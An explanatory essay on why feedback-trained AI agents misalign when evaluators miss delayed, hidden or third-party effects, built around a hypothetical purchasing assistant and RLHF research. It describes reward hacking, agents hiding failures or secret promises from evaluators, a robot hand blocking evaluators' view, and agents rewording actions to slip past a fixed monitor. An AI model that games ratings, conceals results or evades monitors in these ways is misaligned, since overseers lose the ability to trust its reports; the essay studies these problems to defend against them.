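# Why it is hard to align agents with user intentions when feedback misses long-term effects and effects on other agents

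## What does it mean to train an agent on a user's intentions?

An AI agent is a computer program that takes a series of actions, for example in a game, a web browser or a company's accounts, and observes the result of each before taking the next. Agent alignment is the problem of getting an agent to do what its user wants. Developers mostly approach this problem through feedback. People judge what the agent did, and a training procedure adjusts the agent so that it earns better judgements. This can work well when the people judging can see everything that matters at the time. Problems arise when the agent's actions have consequences that appear months later or affect someone who wasn't asked for feedback.

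In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda from the AI laboratory DeepMind, Leike, Krueger and colleagues asked, "How can we create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions?" They started from games, where an Atari score or a board game win defines success. Ordering food, answering email and running a business have no score or winner, and the aim of the task exists only in the user's head, often half-formed. They wanted agents that could still surprise people as the Go program AlphaGo did in 2016, when it played a move that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favor, but not by exploiting a bug in the simulator. To distinguish these two kinds of surprise, an agent needs some understanding of what its user meant.

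Later writers often use a wider definition. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, defines alignment as behaviour in line with "human intentions and values", and cites the 2018 agenda for this definition. Under the narrower definition, an agent that does exactly what a careless user intends is aligned even if it harms other people.

### Policy, reward and return

Suppose a small firm that builds bicycle trailers hands its purchasing to an AI assistant. The owner is the user, the person whose intentions the assistant should carry out. At each step, the assistant receives an observation (a stock count, a price list, an email from a supplier) and takes an action (it places an order, asks for a quote, cancels a contract). It chooses actions according to a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible next action given everything the assistant has observed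 and done so far. The right policy depends on what the owner wants as well as what is in the stockroom. Two firms with the same stock may want different policies if one owner cares more about avoiding high prices and the other about not running out of parts.

Reinforcement learning brings those wants into training as a number. After each step the agent receives a reward, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that lead to more of it. What the algorithm maximises is the return, the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

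$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight on later rewards shrinks.

The designer's choice of discount factor $\gamma$ can determine whether the assistant should switch to a cheaper supplier of wheel bearings. Suppose the switch earns a reward of 10 this week, but the bearings begin to fail twenty weeks later, which should count as −30. With weekly steps and $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward twenty weeks away keeps about 36 per cent of its weight, so the failure counts as −10.8, the return is −0.8, and the assistant should keep its current supplier. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the weight drops to 12 per cent, so the failure counts as −3.6, the return is +6.4, and the assistant should switch.

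All of this assumes that the −30 is included in the sum. For that to happen, a person or program must notice the failed bearings and record a penalty. Otherwise, the switch gives the higher sum for every value of $\gamma$.

### From judgements to a reward model

The owner could try to write the reward as a formula, such as minus the money spent, but an assistant that maximised this would buy nothing. The owner can add terms for stock levels, quality and not annoying the suppliers, and will still have left something out. Leike and colleagues proposed learning the reward from feedback instead. In reward modelling, evaluators judge samples of the agent's behaviour. They may be users, paid raters or other AI models. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict how good the evaluators would find any given behaviour. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to score well with the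 reward model. When the judgements come from people, this is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into the same three parts: feedback collection, reward modelling and policy optimisation.

The version that made the method popular dates from a year before the agenda. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and to move simulated robots without access to the score. Three processes ran side by side:

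1. The agent acted, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its policy to raise the reward that the reward model predicted.
2. The software cut pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour and sent them to a person, who picked the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them.
3. Supervised learning fitted the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.

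The raters were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They spent three to five seconds on a typical pair, and an experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time. They judged less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest.

To get from "this one is better" to a number, the method uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives behaviour A the score $r_A$ and behaviour B the score $r_B$, the predicted probability that an evaluator prefers A is

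$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Let A be an order from the usual bearing supplier, with a score of 2, and B an order from the cheap one, with a score of 1. The scores differ by 1, and $1/(1 + e^{-1})$ is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that the owner will pick A 73 times in 100. The training penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the owner's actual choice. If the owner picks A, the penalty is 0.31. If the owner picks B, it is 1.31, and training then moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73 per cent. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to predict who wins.

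A clip's score is the sum of the predicted rewards at each moment in it. The 2017 formula applies no discount within the clip, so it assumes that the rater does not care when something happens within those two seconds. It also assumes that raters answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because people still make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.

A score in this system measures what an evaluator is likely to choose based on what they saw. Casper and colleagues distinguish human approval, which trains the reward model, from what is truly desirable, which may differ. Evaluators can still take the future into account. An owner who has had trouble with cheap bearings before will mark down an order for them today, and the reward model will learn from that foresight. But if two orders look alike on the screen and the owner doesn't know that they will turn out differently in week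 twenty, the comparisons contain no information about the difference, even if ten thousand more are collected.

Two-second clips were enough for Atari because the game continued after each clip. The reward model also scored later moments, including those in which an earlier mistake took effect, and the reinforcement learning algorithm could trace the loss back to the move that caused it. Working out which action caused an outcome is called credit assignment. Leike and colleagues count it as a merit of reward modelling that the algorithm does this and the user only has to judge outcomes. The purchasing assistant could benefit in the same way only if its training episodes ran to week twenty and beyond.

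*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook updated as recently as September 2026, describes standard RLHF for chatbots, which by contrast treats one prompt and one response as a complete episode. The reward applies to the response as a whole, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 1 because there are no later rewards to discount. The response does not influence which prompt comes next. Developers can also model a conversation of several turns as a longer episode.

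Lambert also describes a penalty that most developers add to keep the policy from drifting too far from the model they started with. They need it because the reward model is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want, and a strongly optimised policy finds ways to earn high reward through behaviour that the designers would reject if they understood it. This is called reward hacking. In one Atari experiment that Leike and colleagues reproduce, researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's reward from the model kept rising while its actual game score collapsed. Fresh feedback during training lets evaluators catch and correct for such loopholes, if they can recognise them.

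### Two assumptions, one agent, one user

The 2018 agenda rests on two assumptions, and Leike and colleagues say that its success is not guaranteed. The first assumption is "We can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy." In support, they argue that most people manage to learn what others want, and that machine learning, given enough labelled examples, has done well with concepts nobody can define, such as what makes an image a picture of a cat.

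The second assumption is that, for many tasks people care about, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the right behaviour. A formal analogy is the problem of finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once, which may take exponential time with known methods, although checking a proposed trip is quick. Similarly, peer reviewers often find it much easier to assess a research paper than to write one. But judging whether "yes" is the correct answer to a hard question can be as difficult as answering it, though evaluation usually becomes easier again if the answer comes with an explanation.

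The paper also gives a short argument that a suitable reward function exists. If there are any histories in which the agent behaves as it should, then good behaviour would be optimal under a function that gives reward every few steps if and only if the history so far is one of them. The argument is sound but helps less than it seems to, because the paper lists four things that could still fail in practice: the reward model may lack the capacity to represent such a function, it may not learn the function from a realistic amount of data, it may not generalise correctly, and the trained policy may not come close enough to the optimum. For long-term effects, the lack of data is the first obstacle, because nobody can label a history whose ending has not happened yet.

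The second assumption is about evaluating outcomes. Taken literally, this is easy for the owner of the trailer firm, who can evaluate a purchasing policy by checking the books in two years. But during training, an evaluator sees only an order and has to forecast its outcome. There is no general reason why forecasting an order's effects should be easier than choosing a good order. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty in the agenda. They include tasks with delayed effects among those that users cannot evaluate directly, giving the example of introducing a new gene into an existing ecosystem, and write that unaided people cannot solve such tasks with reward modelling. They propose recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained on simpler tasks help the user evaluate harder ones.

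The agenda also narrows the problem to a single agent and a single user. It leaves out whose preferences an agent should follow, how to trade one user's preferences off against another's, and when an agent should disobey, though it calls these questions obviously important. That was a sensible place for a research programme to begin in 2018. The agenda claims that its method is neutral between answers to these questions, "provided we can supply enough feedback", but this condition is demanding. The person who packs bearings at the supplier's warehouse has an interest in how the assistant behaves, but nobody is going to ask her for feedback on pairs of purchase orders.

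### Where a training signal can come from

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a paper on work done at OpenAI, sorts tasks by the source of the training signal. Some tasks have an algorithmic signal, because a program can work out how well the agent did, as in a game of Go. Others have a human signal, because a person can demonstrate the task or judge the result, as with labelling images or driving "well". The paper calls the rest "beyond human scale", because a single person can't do them or understand enough of what is happening to judge an agent that does. Examples include making economic policy, managing the security of a large computer network, designing a transit system and long-term prediction.

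The two main examples are hard to evaluate for different reasons. A large network produces more activity in an hour than anyone could read. Economic policy is hard to evaluate largely because its effects take time to appear. A person could eventually judge a policy by looking at economic growth over several years, but such feedback is, in the paper's words, "very slow to learn from".

Even purchasing for a small firm draws on all three sources. A program can check that an order stays within budget, and the owner can say which of two quotes looks better. But neither can determine from an order form whether a purchasing policy will leave the firm stronger in five years, with its suppliers still in business and willing to deal with it.

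In such cases, according to Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, developers find a short-term proxy that correlates with what they want, such as user-reported satisfaction as a stand-in for long-term benefit to society. The correlation may be real before training, but it breaks if an agent maximising the proxy keeps up fraudulent appearances or manipulates users into giving high ratings. In the trailer firm, an assistant trained on the owner's weekly rating could raise its average by buying better, or by leaving late deliveries out of the weekly summary. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei propose iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for hard tasks by having a person, with AI help, break them into easier ones.

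### Side effects, delayed effects and third parties

Feedback tends to miss side effects, delayed effects and effects on third parties. A side effect is a change the agent causes that isn't part of the task and that the user, or someone else affected, would object to. Leike and colleagues list side effects among the standard faults of a badly specified objective, which gives the agent no incentive to avoid them, even when they are irreversible. A delayed effect is a consequence that appears only after the evaluator has given feedback. A third party is a person, organisation or other agent who is affected by the behaviour but isn't asked to judge it.

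One purchase can involve all of these problems, but they can also occur separately, and they need different fixes. If the assistant cancels the yearly inspection of the fire extinguishers to free up money for bearings, the log shows the cancellation the same day, and an owner who looked would object at once. If the bearings fail in week twenty, looking harder in week one would not have helped, but waiting to give feedback would have. If the assistant pays a supplier sixty days late, the supplier has a complaint, but waiting would not change the owner's feedback, because the owner is content with late payment both at the time and afterwards.

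Even a well-informed judgement of a single action can also miss harm that many agents cause together. Suppose two hundred firms use similar assistants, and all the assistants receive a rumour of a bearing shortage on the same day. Each one prudently orders three months' stock, and together the orders create the shortage. These assistants form a multi-agent system, in which several agents act in a shared environment and affect one another's results. An evaluator who sees one order at a time would approve every order that contributed to the shortage.

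### Feedback on current models

Human preference is now one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of reward used for language models: human feedback, automatic checks, and rubrics. Automatic checks are used mostly in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution. Rubrics are lists of explicit criteria that an AI judge applies to a response one by one, with the results combined into a single score. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preferences and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists.

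Developers combine different kinds of feedback, both across stages of training and within a single reward. Lambert describes how the last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, mixes automatically checked reasoning problems with reward models that stand in for general human preferences. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics for research reports and rewards it on three counts: whether its rubric ranks a report that people preferred above one they rejected, whether the rubric has the right format, and whether an AI judge thinks the rubric is good. Only the first rests directly on people's comparisons of reports. The rubrics then supply the reward for a second model, which writes the reports, so the second model's reward is only indirectly based on human judgement.

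For the purchasing assistant, such a mixture might combine a budget check, an AI judge with a list of the owner's rules, and the owner's own ratings of a sample of orders. This would catch more errors than the owner could alone, and more cheaply. But the AI judge reads the same order form on the same day as the owner, so it can't see the order's later effects either, and the budget check will pass the cheap bearings.

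## What happens to consequences that the person giving feedback cannot see?

A consequence can be missing from feedback for four reasons: it hasn't happened yet, it happened where the evaluator couldn't see it, it affected someone nobody asked, or it results only from many actions combined, none of which does visible harm alone. Depending on the reason, the evaluator may have to judge later, observe more, consult the people affected, or judge many actions together.

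Most of the theory concerns partial observability, where the evaluator sees only part of what happened. Casper and colleagues recount an experiment in which evaluators watched flat images of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The agent learned to move the hand between the evaluators' viewpoint and the object instead, because they couldn't tell the difference. An evaluator who has all the information but too little time or attention to use it is in a similar position.

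Automatic evaluators also miss some consequences. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a serious mistake by AI judges that read an agent's transcript. The agent checks the customer's identity, explains its plan and ends with a polished confirmation, and the judge marks the task as done although the booking failed. A program that inspects the booking itself would catch this but can miss other problems. In *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), researchers trained a customer service agent with a reward that checked only the shop's final database, which looks the same whether or not the customer agreed to the agent's action. To test the agent, they deleted the customer's "yes" from conversations and checked whether it asked again. Before training, it asked again 74 per cent of the time and went ahead without an answer 18 per cent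 of the time. After training with simulated customers whose messages always arrived complete, it went ahead 78 per cent of the time.

### The rated part and the unrated part

The true value of a behaviour can be split into two parts:

$$V = R + H$$

Here $R$ is the part of $V$ that evaluators take into account in their ratings, and $H$ is the hidden remainder, which may be good or bad. Training increases $R$, but its effect on $V$ also depends on how $H$ changes.

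Suppose some suppliers use recycled packaging, which the owner would value but never sees. If the packaging has nothing to do with price or delivery time, the assistant's purchases will include about as much of it after training as before. Training leaves $H$ roughly unchanged, so each point gained in $R$ adds about one point to $V$. But if recycled packaging costs more, an assistant that earns its ratings through low prices will buy less of it. If $H$ falls by $k$ points for every point that $R$ gains, $V$ changes by $1 - k$ points. When $k = 0.5$, half of the apparent improvement is real, and when $k = 2$, each extra point of rating makes the firm one point worse off.

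The same thing can happen in a single comparison. Behaviour A is an ordinary order for wheel bearings, which evaluators rate 8. It has no hidden effect, so it is worth 8. Behaviour B is an order at a discount, which evaluators rate 9. The assistant got the discount by promising, in an email that no evaluator reads, that the firm will buy from this supplier for two years. The promise has a hidden effect of −5, so B is worth only 4. The ratings differ by one point, so under the Bradley-Terry model an evaluator prefers B about 73 per cent of the time. An evaluator who knew about the promise would compare 4 with 8 and choose A about 98 per cent of the time.

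Collecting more labels only makes the error more certain. With 11 comparisons, there is about a 5 per cent chance that a majority will favour A by luck. With 101, the chance is less than one in a million. The reward model learns to score B one point higher than A, and a policy that maximises this reward will choose B every time, rather than 73 per cent of the time.

The size of the hidden effect matters. If the promise reduced B's value to the firm by only half a point, to 8.5, B would still be the better order. Incomplete feedback still leads to the right choice of behaviour as long as the best-rated behaviour is also the best one.

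### Why ratings and hidden effects pull against each other

We can expect agents to often improve their ratings at the expense of something unrated, because the things people care about compete for the same money, time and attention. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this mathematically. In the model, a person values several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the agent's objective includes only some of them. The paper proves that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

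Their example is a system that recommends online content. It has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best result is 5 for each, a total of 20. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero and the designers reward only revenue and engagement, because the other two are harder to measure. The system will raise those two to about 7.1 each and let diversity and well-being fall to zero. If it started from the best result, the measured total rises from 10 to 14.1 while the true total falls from 20 to 14.1.

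Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the loss has no limit. Roughly, pushing any attribute to an extreme must eventually bring the true value below any given level, and the unmentioned attributes must be able to fall far enough. Both results assume that every attribute draws on the shared resources and that the agent keeps optimising indefinitely. In their recommender simulation, true value rose at first, then levelled off and fell. A short training run might therefore do some good even with an incomplete objective. If the assistant can avoid a hidden harm without lowering its rating, this model gives no reason to expect that harm.

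### Why the highest ratings deserve the least trust

Hidden effects can distort the results of training even without such a trade-off. The error in a behaviour's rating is the rating minus the behaviour's true value, so a hidden effect of −5 gives an error of +5. An agent that searches for top ratings will find some behaviours that earn them by being good and others that earn them because a positive error raises their rating.

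*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) works out a simple case in which a rating is the sum of true value and an independent error, and both follow a bell curve. Selecting for high ratings then raises both in proportion to their variances, which measure how widely each one spreads around its average. If the variances are equal, a behaviour rated 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. The gain is smaller than the rating suggests, but true value still rises on average whenever the rating does. In the paper's experiments, however, the score that stood in for true value eventually fell, so independent error can't be the whole explanation.

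Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, allowed the error to depend on the true value. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) When both follow bell curves around zero and the search keeps only behaviours with ratings above a very high threshold $m$, their average true value is approximately

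$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, m$$

where $a$ is the variance of the true value, $b$ is the variance of the error and $c$ is their covariance, which is negative if errors tend to be large where true value is low. If true value varies more than the error does, $a + c$ is always positive, and a higher threshold brings higher true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. But the same expression can turn negative if the error varies more than the true value. With $a = 1$, $b = 9$ and $c = -2$, it equals $-m/6$, so each extra point of rating costs a sixth of a point of true value. The discount with the secret promise is an example of this pattern, because the promise both improves the rating and harms the firm.

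Bell curves also make extreme errors very rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve, as with insurance losses, where one disaster can cost more than thousands of ordinary claims. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if the error in a rating is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then selecting for ever higher ratings eventually yields behaviour no better than average. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a worse case, in which heavy-tailed errors are largest where true value is lowest, so selecting for higher ratings drives true value down to its minimum. Which case applies to a real task is an empirical question, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in practice.

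### What the evaluator believes happened

So far, the evaluator has been blind to hidden effects. Real evaluators make guesses about them. An owner who sees an unusually cheap order may suspect a catch. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, built such guesses into the theory of RLHF. Their model works as follows:

1. The agent acts, which produces a sequence of states $s$, the full history of what happened.
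2. An observation function $O$ turns this history into what the evaluator sees, $O(s)$, such as a log. Different histories can produce the same log.
3. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened. It gives a probability $B(s' \mid O(s))$ to each history $s'$ that might lie behind the log.
4. The evaluator compares two logs by the average return they expect under this belief, with the usual Bradley-Terry randomness.

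If $G(s')$ is the true return of a history, the believed return is

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Standard RLHF fits the reward model as if the evaluator had seen the full history. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model converges on the believed return, $G_{\text{obs}}$, up to an irrelevant constant. The best policy under this model maximises average believed return, $J_{\text{obs}}$, rather than average true return, $J$. Lang and colleagues show that the same problem affects direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

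In the trailer firm, suppose the owner thinks a cheap order hides a two-year promise with probability $q$. The believed value of B is then $9 - 5q$, and the owner will prefer it to A only if $q$ is below 0.2, so a little suspicion is enough to correct the mistake. But an honest discount with no promise attached, which is worth 9, looks the same to the owner. If $q$ is 0.3, its believed value is 7.5, and training will steer the assistant away from a good deal.

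Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with the one that has the highest true return. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it makes evaluators overestimate its results more and believe its return is higher. It shows overjustification if it makes evaluators underestimate its results less but has a lower true return, which means the agent gives up too much true return to look as good as it is. The paper compares overjustification to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next steps. Neither definition requires the agent to intend to deceive.

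They also prove that when RLHF selects a worse policy over the truly best one, at least one of these failures must occur. Let $E^+$ be a policy's average overestimation and $E^-$ its average underestimation. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

The selected policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best policy. So it must have a higher $E^+$ (deceptive inflation), a lower $E^-$ (overjustification), or both.

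In one example, an agent installs two pieces of software while an evaluator reads a log, and the agent can suppress error messages during the second installation. The penalty for a visible failure is 5 points. The penalty for a hidden failure is $5 + r$, where $r$ reflects the evaluator's dislike of concealment. If the log contains nothing about the second program, the evaluator believes with probability $p$ that the agent hid a failure, and otherwise that it never tried the installation. The evaluator therefore assigns such a log an expected penalty of $p(5 + r)$, and the agent scores better by hiding a failure whenever this is less than 5. With $r = 5$, the agent learns to hide failures if $p$ is below 50 per cent.

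A more suspicious evaluator can cause overjustification. If the second installation has less than a one in three chance of success, the agent should stop after the first. But then the log would show nothing about the second installation, which would look like concealment to the evaluator. The trained agent therefore attempts it anyway with full logging, and the evaluator usually sees it fail.

In the other example, the agent can learn the wrong behaviour whether the evaluator is trusting or distrustful. A successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the agent produces a long report that the evaluator would rather not read. The agent learns to skip the installation if the evaluator tends to take a missing entry as a sign of success, and to produce the long report if the evaluator tends to take it as a sign of laziness. In simulations, the trained agents switched from one behaviour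 to another almost exactly where the theory predicted. These simulations had only a handful of states and a computer-generated evaluator, so they confirm the argument's logic but don't show how often the problem arises in practice.

The gap between believed and true return closes completely if the evaluator knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly about its effects, because the errors then cancel out on average. Suppose 30 per cent of the assistant's cheap orders involve a hidden promise, and the owner, knowing this, takes 1.5 points off every cheap order. That is too much for the honest orders and too little for the others, but correct for the policy as a whole. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. The owner would also have to revise the figure every time training changed the assistant's behaviour.

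### What no amount of feedback can reveal

Standard RLHF goes wrong partly because it assumes evaluators have seen everything. But even with an exact model of the evaluators' beliefs, an algorithm might not be able to infer what they want.

Suppose two different purchases leave identical order forms, and the owner thinks each is equally likely. The owner's comparisons then depend only on the average value of the two purchases. If the average is 5, the values might be 8 and 2, or 2 and 8. The owner would give the same answers in both cases, so no number of comparisons could distinguish them. If the algorithm picks the wrong pair of values, it will train the assistant to make the worse purchase.

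Lang and colleagues call the set of changes to the return function that would leave every possible comparison the same the ambiguity. In their notation it is

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$$

The first term contains all changes that average out to zero under each of the evaluator's beliefs. The second contains all changes that are possible when a return is a sum of rewards for separate states. This second requirement can reduce or eliminate the ambiguity because it lets the algorithm apply information from one history to another. If the owner has objected to a two-year promise where it was visible, the algorithm can apply the same penalty where it is hidden. The ambiguity disappears in the example with the long report but remains in the one with suppressed error messages, where a return function that fits all the feedback can still give an arbitrarily high reward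 to a successful installation with the messages switched off.

The researchers compared standard RLHF with a version that takes the evaluator's beliefs into account, using four variants of the software examples. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four, while the new version found it in three. The researchers attribute one of these successes to luck, because the feedback had left the answer open. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred return. This is encouraging because nobody will ever know an evaluator's beliefs exactly.

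*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) uses features, such as "the hand grasped the ball" or "the order includes a promise", in place of full histories, because a firm's owner doesn't assign a probability to every possible history of the firm. If evaluators praise a robot because they believe it grasped the ball, the algorithm should reward grasping and not the hand position that fooled them. The ambiguity in their feedback disappears if their beliefs, across everything they evaluate, cover the combinations of features that can occur. If the owner never believes that an order includes a promise, the ratings contain no information about promises. A few cases where a promise is obvious could be enough to work out how much the owner minds promises.

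This recovers what the evaluator values, but the algorithm still needs another way to find out which orders really included a promise. Lang and Forré propose that large pretrained models could supply an approximate list of features, but leave experiments to future work.

The evaluator could also ask the agent what happened, but the agent may have learned to give whatever answer the evaluator would believe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a result of this kind for its formal model of training. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and they follow a learnable pattern, every agent that is "robustly capable" in the paper's sense will simulate the evaluator's judgement instead of reporting the truth. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some later, training may still produce such an agent, because truthful and simulating agents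 give the same answers during training.

All of this concerns facts that already exist when the evaluator gives feedback. *RLHS* (2025) studies ratings that people give before they know the outcome. It points out that people can also mispredict what will happen to them after an interaction ends, and that the analysis by Lang and colleagues doesn't cover this. A better model of the owner's beliefs also wouldn't account for the interests of the supplier's staff if the owner doesn't care about them.

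### Evaluation error in language-model agents

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, applied this theory to agents built on language models. They combine over- and underestimation into one number for each policy $\pi$, the evaluation error:

$$\Delta_{\text{eval}}(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

Training can select a worse policy over the best one only if the worse policy's evaluation error is larger by at least the difference in their true returns. In the bearings example, A has an evaluation error of 0 and B has an error of 5. B's true return is only 4 points lower than A's, so training selects B.

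Their remedy is to offset this advantage with a penalty. A second model, the monitor, reads the full record of what the agent did and describes any deception it finds, citing evidence. A third model, the verifier, checks whether the evidence is in the record and supports the accusation. If so, the agent loses reward and the monitor gains some. The monitor keeps learning alongside the agent. Li and colleagues prove that with a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, the agent's best strategy is not to deceive, provided that at least one of the truly best policies is free of deception. The result also holds for an imperfect verifier if its errors are small enough and the penalty still outweighs what the agent gains from deception.

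They tested the method on three small language models. In one task, the agents had to answer questions by searching for information, but could also use a forbidden tool that gave them the correct answers. The reward for the final answer did not depend on whether they had used the tool. The researchers first trained the agents on this reward alone, then tried to correct the resulting behaviour with different kinds of monitoring. The table shows how often the agents used the forbidden tool, in per cent.

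| Model | Before training | Trained on task reward alone | With a fixed monitor | With a monitor that keeps learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.2 | 99.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1 | 100.0 | 37.0 | 0.0 |

After training with the learning monitor, the agents answered 38 to 47 per cent of questions correctly without the tool, compared with 16 to 33 per cent before training. According to Li and colleagues, the fixed monitor failed because the agents explored different ways of describing their actions until one got past it, and training then reinforced that description.

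The results are less clear in a role-playing task, in which the user asks the agent about a hidden motive or a mistake that only the agent knows about. Training on reward alone raised the rate of deception from 88 to 93 per cent in one model but lowered it in the other two, from 81 to 77 per cent and from 69 to 31 per cent. These figures do not match the paper's statement that such training drove deception to nearly 100 per cent in all tasks. The learning monitor reduced deception to between 6 and 9 per cent. Another language model judged whether the agent's answers were deceptive, and it agreed with human annotators on 93 per cent of 480 samples.

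The method depends heavily on the verifier. When the verifier had to give a score without first reasoning step by step, it rejected 87 per cent of valid accusations, and the agent went back to using the forbidden tool on almost every question. The monitor looks only for deception, and only in the record of the agent's actions. It could find the secret promise to the bearing supplier, because the email is in that record. It would have no reason to flag a late payment that the assistant reported openly, even if the supplier could not pay its staff that month.

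## Why not wait for the outcome and score that?

The trailer firm's owner could withhold the reward for a bearing order until week twenty, when the bearings have either failed or held up. The return would then include the 30-point penalty, and nobody would need to forecast anything.

Waiting for the outcome works very well for some tasks. In Go, a move can decide the game a hundred moves later, and only the final score counts. Yet Christiano and colleagues' 2018 paper on iterated amplification treats the training signal for Go as trivial to generate. A computer can play a whole game quickly, apply the rules without error and start again from an empty board, so an agent can learn from a huge number of outcomes. Delay alone is no obstacle when a program can simulate outcomes quickly and score them correctly. But the purchasing assistant works with real bearings, which take twenty weeks to wear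 out however fast the computer is. A simulation could train the assistant directly or show evaluators a likely outcome, but it would help only as far as it predicted wear, prices and suppliers correctly.

### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose the assistant makes just one kind of decision, between two bearing suppliers, and the owner scores each order correctly a year later. The scores will vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the supplier, such as wet weather or a careless mechanic. Let $d$ be the difference between the suppliers' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores, which measures how widely they spread. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the owner needs about

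$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

orders from each supplier. If $d$ is 0.1, that means 1,600 orders from each. A difference half as large would take four times as many.

At ten bearing orders a week, the firm would need six years to place 3,200 orders. A developer that pooled the records of two hundred such firms would need less than two weeks, but it would still wait a year for the scores, which would be enough for one update to the policy. The updated assistant behaves differently, so the developer needs new outcomes to improve it further. Ten successive updates would take ten years, no matter how many firms take part.

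The developer could start a new batch of orders every month, but each update would still rely on the results of a policy at least a year old. The developer could also make many updates from one set of old records. According to *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), learning from records avoids the dangers of live experiments, but the agent may behave unpredictably if real conditions differ even slightly from what the records cover. An assistant that learns to favour a new type of supplier will soon face situations that are not in any record.

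Even large online platforms, which have more cases to learn from than almost anyone, can't wait for long-term outcomes. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (2026), by Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, draws on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year, and a typical experiment lasts three days to three months. The participants agreed that their companies care most about longer-term results, but that running typical experiments long enough to observe those results would be infeasible.

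The thing being tested also tends to change during a long experiment. According to Sigerson and colleagues, developers keep revising the feature, algorithms change as they train on new data, and new users join who differ from the original ones. By the time the trailer firm gets its scores, the supplier may have moved to a new factory and the developer may have replaced the model behind the assistant, so the scores would be for a product and an agent that no longer exist.

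Some outcomes are also too harmful to learn from by repetition. An assistant can't learn by bankrupting its firm thousands of times, as a Go program can learn by losing thousands of games. Suppose a certain purchasing habit bankrupts the firm once in every 10,000 orders. A sample of 1,600 orders has an 85 per cent chance of containing no bankruptcy, in which case the habit would look safe. If a bankruptcy did occur, the developer could use it to train other firms' assistants, but that wouldn't help the bankrupt firm.

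### One score for a thousand actions

An assistant that takes ten actions every working day will have taken 1,000 after twenty weeks. If the firm does badly over that time, a single low score doesn't show whether the bearings, a missed discount or a rude email was to blame. This is the credit assignment problem from the first section, with a much longer episode.

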